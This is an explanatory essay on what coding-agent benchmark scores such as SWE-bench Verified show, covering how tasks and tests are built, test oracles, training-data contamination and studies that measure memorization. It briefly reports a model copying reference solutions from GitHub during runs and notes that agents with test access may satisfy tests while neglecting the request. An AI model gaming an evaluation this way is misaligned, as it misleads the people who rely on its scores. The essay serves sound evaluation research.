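# What benchmark scores certify about coding agents

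## How is a coding agent scored, and what is the score taken to show?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a software task. A benchmark for coding agents is a fixed collection of such tasks, with a procedure that marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The agent's score is usually the share of tasks it passes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and some also use them internally. OpenAI, for example, used SWE-bench as one of several checks on how far its models could act on their own, within its framework for tracking catastrophic risks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) calls the pass rate the field's "working proxy" for whether the agent delivered what it was asked to build.

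How good a proxy it is depends on what happens between the task and the number.

### One task, from issue to verdict

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there in tickets called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Every SWE-bench task is an issue that a merged pull request has already resolved, so each has a human solution.

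One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included a few lines of code that reproduce the crash. This report is the agent's specification, which defines what it has to build or fix. Every specification in SWE-bench is a prose description like this one, but other evaluations use a working program that the agent must imitate.

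Along with the issue, the agent gets a snapshot of the repository (the project's files and their history) from just before the developers merged their fix. The research group Epoch AI, which has published ready-made environments for the benchmark, describes the set-up scripts for a task from the web framework Django. The scripts install Python 3.6 and a long list of libraries, copy the project from GitHub, reset it to a particular saved state and remove the link to the online original. All of this sits in a container, an isolated environment where the agent can run and break things freely. One possible leak is that the copy includes the project's full history, from which Epoch AI's engineer thought an agent could in some circumstances recover versions later than the fix.

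The model reaches the files through a harness, the software around it that provides tools, prompts and limits during a run (many authors say "scaffold"). *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a harness called SWE-agent, which shows the model a hundred lines of a file at a time, checks edits with a program that flags likely mistakes, and has its own search command. The same model can produce a different result in a different harness, so a score applies to the model and harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore names both in its coding results, with 67 points for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and 70 for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's. The first SWE-bench experiments, reported in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), used no agent. They put the issue and some automatically retrieved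 files into a single prompt and asked the model for a fix in one response. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

When the agent stops, its edits become a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The grading program installs the project from a clean copy of the snapshot and adds the test files from the developers' pull request, which the agent has never seen. It then applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in those files. If the patch does not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the agent scores zero on the task. Otherwise the score depends on two lists of tests.

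- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check whether the agent has resolved the issue. For the SymPy task, the developers added a line asserting that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the agent has not broken something that already worked.

The patch must pass every test on both lists, and a test with no result counts as a failure. There is no partial credit. A patch that cures the bug but breaks one old behaviour earns the same zero as a patch that does nothing. The benchmark's headline number, the resolve rate, is then

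resolve rate = (tasks on which the patch passes every required test) / (all tasks).

The median task in the data of Jimenez and colleagues has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks whether the agent fixed the actual bug. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so the rest of the project's test suite never runs.

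### Building SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed a test file. They then ran each candidate's tests with and without the developers' fix, and removed candidates if the project would not install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests appeared to call a function introduced by the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

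For each task, the team split the developers' pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference solution, called the gold patch. The median gold patch changes about 15 lines, and most gold patches stay within a single function.

The process needs very little human labour and can keep producing new tasks as long as people file issues. But the developers wrote the tests for their own fix and had no reason to make them fair to someone working only from the issue's description. OpenAI gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether he was missing something. The developers responded by deprecating the argument, and they agreed on the wording of a warning in the pull request discussion. The code passes the fail-to-pass test only if it produces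 that exact warning. An agent sees neither the discussion nor the test, so it could repair the argument correctly and still fail.

In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team set out to remove such cases. They recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue text underspecified the problem and, separately, on how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A task was discarded if any reviewer gave it a 2 or higher on either question. Reviewers flagged the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Counting other major flaws, 68.3% of the tasks were discarded, leaving roughly 540. To choose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from these, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random.

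OpenAI concedes that this filter probably removed some good tasks. More importantly, it mainly screened for tests that were too strict. Reviewers rated that problem on a scale, but they could report tests that were too lenient only in a free-text box for other serious problems. "Verified" therefore mainly means that a competent solver has a fair chance of passing, and it is much weaker evidence that every passing solution is correct.

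The filters also shaped the kind of work in the benchmark. According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers estimated that 39% of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. About 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. This is roughly the mix one would expect from the selection rules, because a pull request that closes one issue and includes its own test tends to be a small, isolated repair, and the reviewers would have removed vaguely worded requests.

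SWE-bench Verified became one of the most prominent tests of coding agents, though OpenAI has since stopped supporting it and SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. In 2026, companies reported scores on a wider range of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists results on SWE-bench Pro and on FrontierCode, which judges work on demanding coding tasks by production standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* features Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, and OSWorld, which tests operating a computer through its screen.

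### Tests as oracles

Software engineers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a result is correct. A test suite can be an oracle, and so can a person, a reference program or an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares solutions). Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey from 2015, define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. They compare it with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has except in trivial cases. Write D(a) for the real oracle's acceptance of some behaviour a, and G(a) for the ground truth's. Then:

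- D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

A benchmark's oracle, the check that decides whether a solution passes, can be wrong in two ways. An unsound oracle passes some incorrect or partial solutions (false acceptance), and an incomplete oracle fails some correct ones (false rejection). Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

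A full check needs a full specification, but developers rarely write one, and those that exist soon fall out of date. Testers can instead use a partial oracle, which checks only some of the required behaviour. Both of SWE-bench's test lists are partial oracles. The pass-to-pass tests are what the survey calls regression tests, which rest on the assumption that whatever the previous version of the program did was correct. The fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour only in the cases the developers happened to test.

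For `kernS`, that sample is the one expression from the bug report. The reviewer who examined this task for OpenAI gave the test the best possible rating and commented that it would cover all possible solutions. The test does accept every proper fix, since any such fix will return the right answer for that expression. This property, completeness, is what the reviewers were meant to assess. The test does not ensure soundness, because a patch that handled this expression but still crashed on a similar one would also pass the new test.

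Better specifications do not remove the problem. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a working program as the specification, a data table written in the web framework React, and asked for a reusable library with the same behaviour in a different framework, Angular. Whatever the React table does is correct by definition. But the agents' work is judged by 222 hidden tests, each of which compares one observable behaviour, and the team describes them as a strict subset of full equivalence. A faithful copy passes them all, but even when every test result is correct, a copy that passes may still differ from the original in some untested behaviour or lack a property that no test checks, such as being reusable.

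### From passing tests to useful work

When someone cites a benchmark score as evidence of what an agent can do, they usually have in mind one of the later claims in this series:

1. The agent's patches passed these tests.
2. The agent did these tasks.
3. The agent can do tasks like these.
4. The agent is useful in real projects.

The grading program observes only the first. Each of the others needs a further inference, and different errors threaten each one.

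Passing the tests shows that an agent did the task only if the oracle, the check that decides pass or fail, is reliable. This inference fails when the tests accept an incorrect solution. It can also fail when an agent has access to the tests while it works, because the agent may build whatever satisfies them and neglect the rest of the request. If an LLM judge replaces the tests, the judge's biases can undermine the same inference. When the oracle rejects correct solutions, failures become unreliable evidence that the agent could not do the task. False acceptances and false rejections can also cancel in the average, so a plausible resolve rate does not prove that the individual verdicts are sound.

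Even if an agent really did the tasks, whether it can do others like them depends partly on how it did these. SWE-bench's issues and gold patches are all public, so contamination (the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in the model's training data) is likely. Recall of this material, called memorization, may or may not help the model pass, but an agent that reproduces a remembered gold patch has shown little about how it would handle an unfamiliar bug. The score is also weaker evidence of performance on other tasks if it depends heavily on a particular harness, the number of attempts allowed, or chance in a small sample. Even without these problems, SWE-bench's twelve Python projects are a narrow basis for generalizing.

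Usefulness in real projects also depends on whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which maintainers care about but unit tests mostly do not check. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged this in the original paper, calling testing by execution alone "insufficient to guarantee reliable performance" because generated code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than what people write. Real projects also include work that the selection rules exclude, such as designing a new feature from a vague request or navigating a private codebase that no model has seen.

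A score *certifies* one of these claims when the evaluation's design rules out other explanations for that score. This standard applies to each claim separately. For instance, if every issue in a benchmark dates from after the model's training, the model cannot have scored well by recalling the gold patches, but it could still have scored well because the tests were lenient.

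## How much of a score is memory of the benchmark?

Companies train language models on large collections of public code, and SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, so some contamination is close to certain. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a 2024 count in which 94% of SWE-bench's issues were older than the most common models' training cutoffs, the dates of the newest material in their training data.

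Much of the published evidence, though, concerns only whether a model has seen a task, not whether that raised its score. A model may have read a fix and be unable to recall it, or it may recall a fix it could have worked out anyway. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked at the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. They found 30 tasks that all ten failed even though the fix had probably been in the training data, and in 16 of these the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place. All ten also solved 61 tasks whose fix had probably not been in the training data.

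### What there is to remember

Remembering the issue text helps an agent least, since every agent receives it at the start. The text matters mainly as a cue for recalling the rest.

Knowing the gold patch helps a model far more, and a model can learn it without reading the pull request. Once maintainers merge a fix, later copies of the project contain the repaired code until someone rewrites it. Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a public collection of code that ends in September 2023, and found all twelve of SWE-bench Verified's projects and 78.9% of the fixes. An earlier study that Prathifkumar and colleagues cite reported a leak of only 10.6% for the open code model StarCoder. That study searched the training data for duplicates of the benchmark's entries, so it would probably have missed a repaired function inside a copy of Django.

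Release notes and documentation can also reveal what a benchmark's tests require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Remembering such a name can help a model pass a test that requires more than the issue states.

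A model can also earn part of its score from general familiarity with a famous project. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, used a language model to write 528 new questions about the code of ten SWE-bench projects and put them to four models that could not open any files. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the models averaged between 0.44 and 0.56. When they could read the code, stripped of comments and documentation, they averaged between 0.77 and 0.89. Because the questions were new, no model could have memorized the answers. Some of the credit without files will have come from plausible guesses, but the rest must have come from general knowledge of how these projects work.

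Two other leaks resemble memory but don't come from training. Sometimes the issue contains the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review that found this in 32.67% of successful patches. An agent with internet access can also download the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

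### Has the model seen the tasks?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that sometimes lets an outsider prove a model was exposed to an ordinary test set, using the probabilities the model assigns to text.

A language model assigns a probability to any stretch of text. In most benchmarks the order of the examples is arbitrary, but every copy of the file keeps the order the publisher chose. A model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. Training on the file raises the probability of that exact sequence, so a contaminated model will tend to give it a higher probability than a shuffled one.

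The simplest version of the test computes the log-probability of the dataset in its published order and in m random orders. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffles that the model finds more probable) / (m + 1).

A small p means that a model with no exposure would rarely favour the published order so strongly. But p can never fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the dataset into consecutive pieces, shuffle within each piece, and compute for piece i

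sᵢ = log-probability in the published order − average log-probability over the shuffles.

Without contamination, these differences should average zero. A t-test, the standard check on whether a mean differs from zero, shows whether their average is higher than chance would explain.

To see how sensitive the test is, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch and planted ten test sets in its training data, each between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set planted ten times or more and missed all three planted once. A follow-up put the threshold for reliable detection at about four copies. The team then checked public models such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B for contamination by eight well-known benchmarks and found little, apart from mild signs for one large exam collection and a borderline result for Mistral on a science quiz. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test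 to multilingual datasets and flagged every open model it tried except one.

The test is poorly suited to coding benchmarks. It requires log-probabilities, but many commercial models return only text. It also requires the benchmark's items to be in an arbitrary order. SWE-bench's task identifiers contain a project name and a number, so a list sorted by identifier would break the test's guarantee. The most serious problem is that the test detects only models trained on the benchmark file itself. A model trained on Django's GitHub pages could have been exposed to every Django issue and fix in SWE-bench, but never in the benchmark's order, and the test would not detect this. Even a positive result would prove only exposure, not how many points it added to the score.

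OpenAI took a more direct route in February 2026 and asked the models what they remembered. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The targets of the probe were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and GPT-5 did the questioning:

1. For each SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the gold patch and the tests.
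2. It then had 15 turns to draw task details out of the target model. It could vary the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the target's reply.
3. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could change its approach in response.
4. Where the rating was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its own questions. OpenAI staff read the examples that they went on to publish.

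GPT-5.2 received a task identifier and part of one sentence, about avoiding a database query when the username is `None`. It named the right file and method in Django and wrote the exact condition that the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 received a task identifier from the astronomy library Astropy and a one-line summary of the change. It quoted a code comment and the four lines below it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and produced a close version of the issue text and a correct patch, including the line numbers.

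Some of these examples are stronger than others. A good programmer given GPT-5.2's hint might well write a similar condition, although the hint did not mention the check for a missing password that the model also included. The gold patch deletes the lines Claude quoted, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix. Claude had certainly memorized part of Astropy, but it could have done so without reading the pull request or the benchmark. Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without memorization, because the identifier gives only the project and a number.

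OpenAI concluded that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish the share of tasks affected, and it gave no estimate of the effect on scores beyond the 31 suspicious successes.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models show signs of having seen SWE-bench Verified tasks before. Experts split each issue into small pieces of information, revealed them gradually to models that could not see the code, and checked each reply for correct details that nobody had yet supplied. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks produced clear evidence of a leak, and for more than 18% the model recalled concrete content from the patch or the tests. The larger figure also counts tasks where the model only named the right file or described the logic of the repair, and a reviewer cannot always tell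 whether the model recalled these details or inferred them.

A model's successful patches reveal less about memorization than its answers to such questions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on work such as refactoring, compared passing solutions with the gold patches and found little overlap: 0.10 and 0.16 on two similarity measures for Claude Opus 4.7, and slightly less for GPT-5.4. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely on those tasks, but a model could still have remembered the idea of a fix and written its own version.

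### Knowing which file to open

Prathifkumar and colleagues tested for memory of the benchmark with a task that should be nearly impossible without it. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the text of an issue, with no code, and asked which files the fix would change. In an easier version, the models also received a list of the project's file paths. The team compared results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with results on 500 issues from five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and on two monthly sets of newer issues from the SWE-rebench benchmark. The results for Claude 3.5 were as follows, and those for Claude 3.7 were similar.

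| Issues | Issue only: found all files | Issue only: found at least one | With paths: found all files | With paths: found at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65% | 72.8% | 76% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 43% | 21% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

The paper's main claim, that the models had probably seen the tasks, rests on the columns for finding all files, where Claude did roughly two to five times better on SWE-bench Verified than on the other sets. But these scores also depend on how many files a fix touches. On the January issues, with paths supplied, Claude found at least one correct file 87% of the time and all of them only 43% of the time, so many of those fixes must span several files. On SWE-bench Verified the two figures are close together,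 as expected for a benchmark of small repairs. Some of the gap between the sets therefore comes from the size of the fixes.

The columns for finding at least one file avoid that problem, but they err somewhat in the other direction, because a fix with several files offers more chances of a hit. With the issue alone, Claude still did about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the newer issues. Adding the paths raised its result by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 52 points on the January set. That made its January result the higher of the two, an exception to the paper's statement that results were always higher on SWE-bench Verified. So Claude did worse on the newer issues mostly because it didn't know the file names, whereas it already knew many of those in SWE-bench's projects.

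That is good evidence that Claude knew the projects, but weaker evidence that it remembered these particular issues, since knowing Django's layout would produce much the same pattern. *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, an earlier study, found a similar gap with more models. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues' summary, models located the faulty files from the issue alone in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in under 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. Neither experiment measured whether models solved the tasks. A real agent can list the files itself, so it could still fix the bug without this familiarity, perhaps after a longer search.

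### Does exposure raise the resolve rate?

One way to find out is to drop the tasks that a model has probably seen and recompute its score. Wu and colleagues did this in two steps. They first tested whether a model had trained on a given project, by showing it the beginning of a code fragment that recurs there and counting how often it supplied the rare word that came next. If a model with no exposure would succeed with probability P₀ on each try, the chance of k or more hits in n tries is

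p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

and a small p suggests that the project was in the training data. Every commercial model they examined appeared to have trained on every project in the benchmark. They then checked whether each fix was still present in the project's code at the model's cutoff, and if so they removed the task.

GPT-4's best score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative drop of 42.5%. For models released in 2025, the drop was mostly between 5% and 15%. Claude 4, for instance, fell from 76.8% to 70.1%.

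The remaining tasks are harder, which explains some of the drop without any role for memory. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark and 14% of the tasks that remained for Claude 4. Had Claude 4 kept its original pass rate within each difficulty band, its score would still have fallen to 73.4%, so the harder mix accounts for about half of its loss. The other half, about three points, could easily be due to chance in a sample of 174 tasks. For GPT-4, the harder mix explains only about a quarter of the drop. The method also mostly keeps tasks whose fixes developers have since rewritten or removed, and code that changes so often may be harder to repair for reasons unrelated to memory.

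Chen and colleagues avoid comparing different tasks. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, disguises the project and leaves the bug alone, so that a model faces the same problem without its familiar surroundings. It makes four kinds of change:

- **Rewording the issue.** One language model paraphrases and reorders the issue text, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
- **Renaming.** The system replaces the project's own names for files, modules, classes and functions, and does so consistently. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` everywhere else. The real project keeps its names. A translator sits between it and the agent, converting everything the agent reads and every command it sends.
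- **Reordering.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within their files, as far as the dependencies between them allow.
- **Rewriting.** An agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different and behaves the same.

After reordering or rewriting, the system runs the benchmark's own tests. The pass-to-pass tests must still pass and the fail-to-pass tests must still fail, which confirms that the bug remains and that nothing else the tests cover has broken. The team made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. All models ran in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent.

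| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes | Extra actions, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | +61.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | +76.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | +116.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | +81.1% |

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three of the models and by 14.4 points for Gemini. The team ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, so its drop on the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

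Renaming alone lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which accounts for DeepSeek's entire drop and most of GPT 5.1's. Reordering lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting by 1.2 to 2.8. Rewording the issue didn't change the two OpenAI models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The agents also worked much longer. The two models that the team analysed in detail used more than 80% of their extra actions to explore the project by listing directories, searching, reading files and running small probes. In one Django task about the method `get_FOO_display()`, the agent originally searched for that pattern in the right folder almost at once. In the disguised project, it looked through the source and test files first, and took 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same patch.

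### Answers, names or confusion?

Chen and colleagues read these drops as a sign that the models rely on familiar features of the projects. At least two other explanations are possible. The models might have remembered the actual fixes but been unable to apply them under new names, or the new names might be bad. `LedgerSuite` doesn't describe what the class does as `QuerySet` does, so a human newcomer to Django would also work more slowly in the disguised version.

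To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, the team applied it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with the original names and with the disguise.

One model solving 19 tasks each time is weak evidence that the disguise is harmless. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which a few lucky runs could hide. The tasks this model can solve in such a hard set may also be the simplest ones, which need little exploration whatever the names are.

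The number of actions is better evidence, because it draws on all 110 tasks, not just the 19 successes. The disguise increased the number of actions by 8% on these newer tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. It seems more likely that the disguise takes away something the model had on SWE-bench Verified and mostly lacked on the newer tasks than that odd names are the main problem, since odd names should have hindered the agent about as much on both sets.

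The control cannot separate memory of the answers from familiarity with the names, since both would be weaker in newer tasks. Other results fit better with familiarity with the names. Nearly all the extra work was exploration. Chen and colleagues also note that even among the new tasks, the number of actions rose more in old and widely used projects, where the model could know the code but not the fix. Renaming also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's marks on questions about three projects outside SWE-bench by about 4 points out of 100, although DeepSeek's hardly changed. Some memory of answers probably contributes too, because a remembered patch is full of the project's names and becomes harder to use after renaming. A cleaner experiment would disguise famous projects like Django and use only bugs reported after the model's cutoff, so that remembered fixes could not explain any loss of points.

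The 6 to 11 point figure is not a general measure of how far memory inflates SWE-bench scores. The true effect would be larger if models recognized famous bugs through the disguise, and smaller if the names confused them. Three of the four models are also small, cheap versions of their families. DeepSeek, the strongest of the four, lost the least, and Wu and colleagues also found smaller drops in more capable models. Stronger agents can probably search for information that weaker ones have to remember.

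Whether familiarity counts as an error depends on the claim. A model that knows Django's layout is a better tool for the team that maintains Django, and the score reflects that fairly. A company with a private codebase gets no such benefit, so the score overstates how quickly the agent will find its way around that codebase and, for some models, how many bugs it will fix. A remembered gold patch helps neither group, since the developers have already fixed that bug.

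### Tasks the model cannot have seen

The obvious remedy is to use tasks newer than the model. LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite for this approach, recorded the publication date of each programming contest problem so that anyone could score a model using only problems published after its training cutoff. *SWE-rebench* (2025) does the same for coding agents. An automated pipeline collects fresh GitHub issues and their fixes, the team runs every model in the same harness, and the leaderboard marks results where a leak is possible. According to *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026), the curated set had grown to 860 Python tasks in monthly batches by June 2026.

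AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on the 48 tasks of the January 2026 batch and 65.3%, the highest score, on the 57 tasks of the February batch. The model had not improved by 14 points in a month. With about 50 tasks, chance variation in which issues are included gives a standard error of about seven points. The organizers had also replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on how much text the model can hold in view, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*.

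The same article puts the leading models at around 80% on SWE-bench Verified and takes the difference as a sign of contamination, which may be partly right. But human reviewers picked SWE-bench Verified's tasks for being solvable, and a month of fresh issues may not be as easy, so the comparison can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the March 2026 tasks, a gap of almost 30 points, while the full disguise lowered its score by only 11.

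A task created after a model's training cutoff rules out memory of the task's gold patch, as long as the cutoff date is right. Companies do not always publish that date, and Wu and colleagues had to assume a cutoff three months before release when none was stated. The protection is also temporary, because issues from February 2026 could be in the training data of any model with a later cutoff. And a new issue in an old project does not remove the model's knowledge of that project. Excluding that familiarity as well requires new or obscure projects, or a disguise like the one Chen and colleagues built.

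Fixed public sets have none of this protection, and they produce some of the highest scores. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues report results from 87.2% for Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5. They cut agents off from the internet and removed the fixes from the project history, so an agent can't look up the answer during the run. These steps don't remove what a model learned in training, and the team left every reference solution as it was in the earlier public version. When OpenAI probed that earlier version in February 2026, it found that contamination was much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified and that no model reproduced a complete reference solution. The solutions have had more time to enter the training data of models trained since then.

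Some developers try to exclude memorized tasks from their scores on public benchmarks. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. The remaining tasks may be harder or easier than the full set, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, and readers have to trust the company's screening of its own model.

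Private tasks protect better against memorization. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks whose tasks experts write from scratch and never publish, though it concedes that they are expensive. Researchers found many of SWE-bench's flaws by inspecting its tasks for bad tests and vague instructions, which outsiders cannot do with private tasks. If the company that trains the model also owns the tasks, outsiders have to trust it to keep them out of the training data. Held-out tasks can also be based on public code. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 held-out tasks that require an agent to rebuild a program it can run but not read, and the original programs are public projects that some models have probably trained on. Vetto argues that a model that has read a program cannot necessarily reconstruct it from its behaviour. That is plausible, and the same reasoning supports asking agents to port code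 to a different framework, as Ma and colleagues did.

The easiest precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that AI developers can find and remove those files before training. OpenAI recommends using canaries along with password protection. Both depend on other people being careful. A canary does nothing unless developers filter for it, and it is lost when someone copies a task into a blog post without it. For a benchmark like SWE-bench, these measures also protect only the benchmark's own files, while the original issues and fixes are still on GitHub without a canary.

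## How often do the tests reject correct code?

SWE-bench evaluates an agent's solution with the tests that developers wrote for their own fix. An equally good solution can fail if those tests depend on a choice the developers made that isn't mentioned in the issue.

Tests hidden from the agent can be fair if they check only what the specification requires. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents that includes an audit of benchmark validity, distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a specification requires a program that reads any valid JSON file, a benchmark can fairly test it on a JSON file the agent has never seen. If the specification requires JSON and CSV, and the tests also check YAML, they enforce an unstated requirement. So does a test that accepts only one exact wording for an error log when the specification doesn't give that wording.

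### Two tasks that fail good fixes

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers use to declare, for example, that a value is a string. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the hidden test file imports it. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. Every required test in the file then counts as a failure, including any unrelated to type hints.

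The other task is about SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also closed two other issues and extended the function to non-prime moduli. SWE-bench Verified's description contains only the report about zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

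OpenAI called the pylint tests "narrow" because they accept only one way of making the requested change, and the SymPy tests "wide" because they check for behavior not requested in the issue. Both tasks had passed the 2024 review. An over-strict test is easy to miss because it looks sensible next to the developers' own solution. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task to deprecate a template filter, where the test requires the exact text of the warning. Human reviewers marked the test as inadequate. A language model doing the same job approved it, and changed its verdict only when given a guideline, drawn from earlier cases, against enforcing details that the task does not require.

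### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The 2024 review gave an early indication of how much unfair tasks can lower a score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, using the best available harness for each. Some of the increase came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed tasks that no one could pass.

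In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, of the tasks that remained. It took 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- Narrow tests affected 35.5%, about 49 tasks.
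- Wide tests affected 18.8%, about 26 tasks.
- Other problems affected 5.1%, about 7 tasks.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks examined, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The 59.4% rate among the audited tasks is far too high for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 struggled with them, and tests that reject correct solutions are one of the main reasons a capable model struggles. o3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests cannot be rejecting every reasonable solution. Some of those tests may still be too strict in ways that o3 happened to satisfy, but the engineers did not examine them.

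In 2024, reviewers flagged the tests for 61.1% of tasks from the original benchmark. The 59.4% is close to that figure only by coincidence, because it covers roughly the hardest quarter of the tasks left after the filtering.

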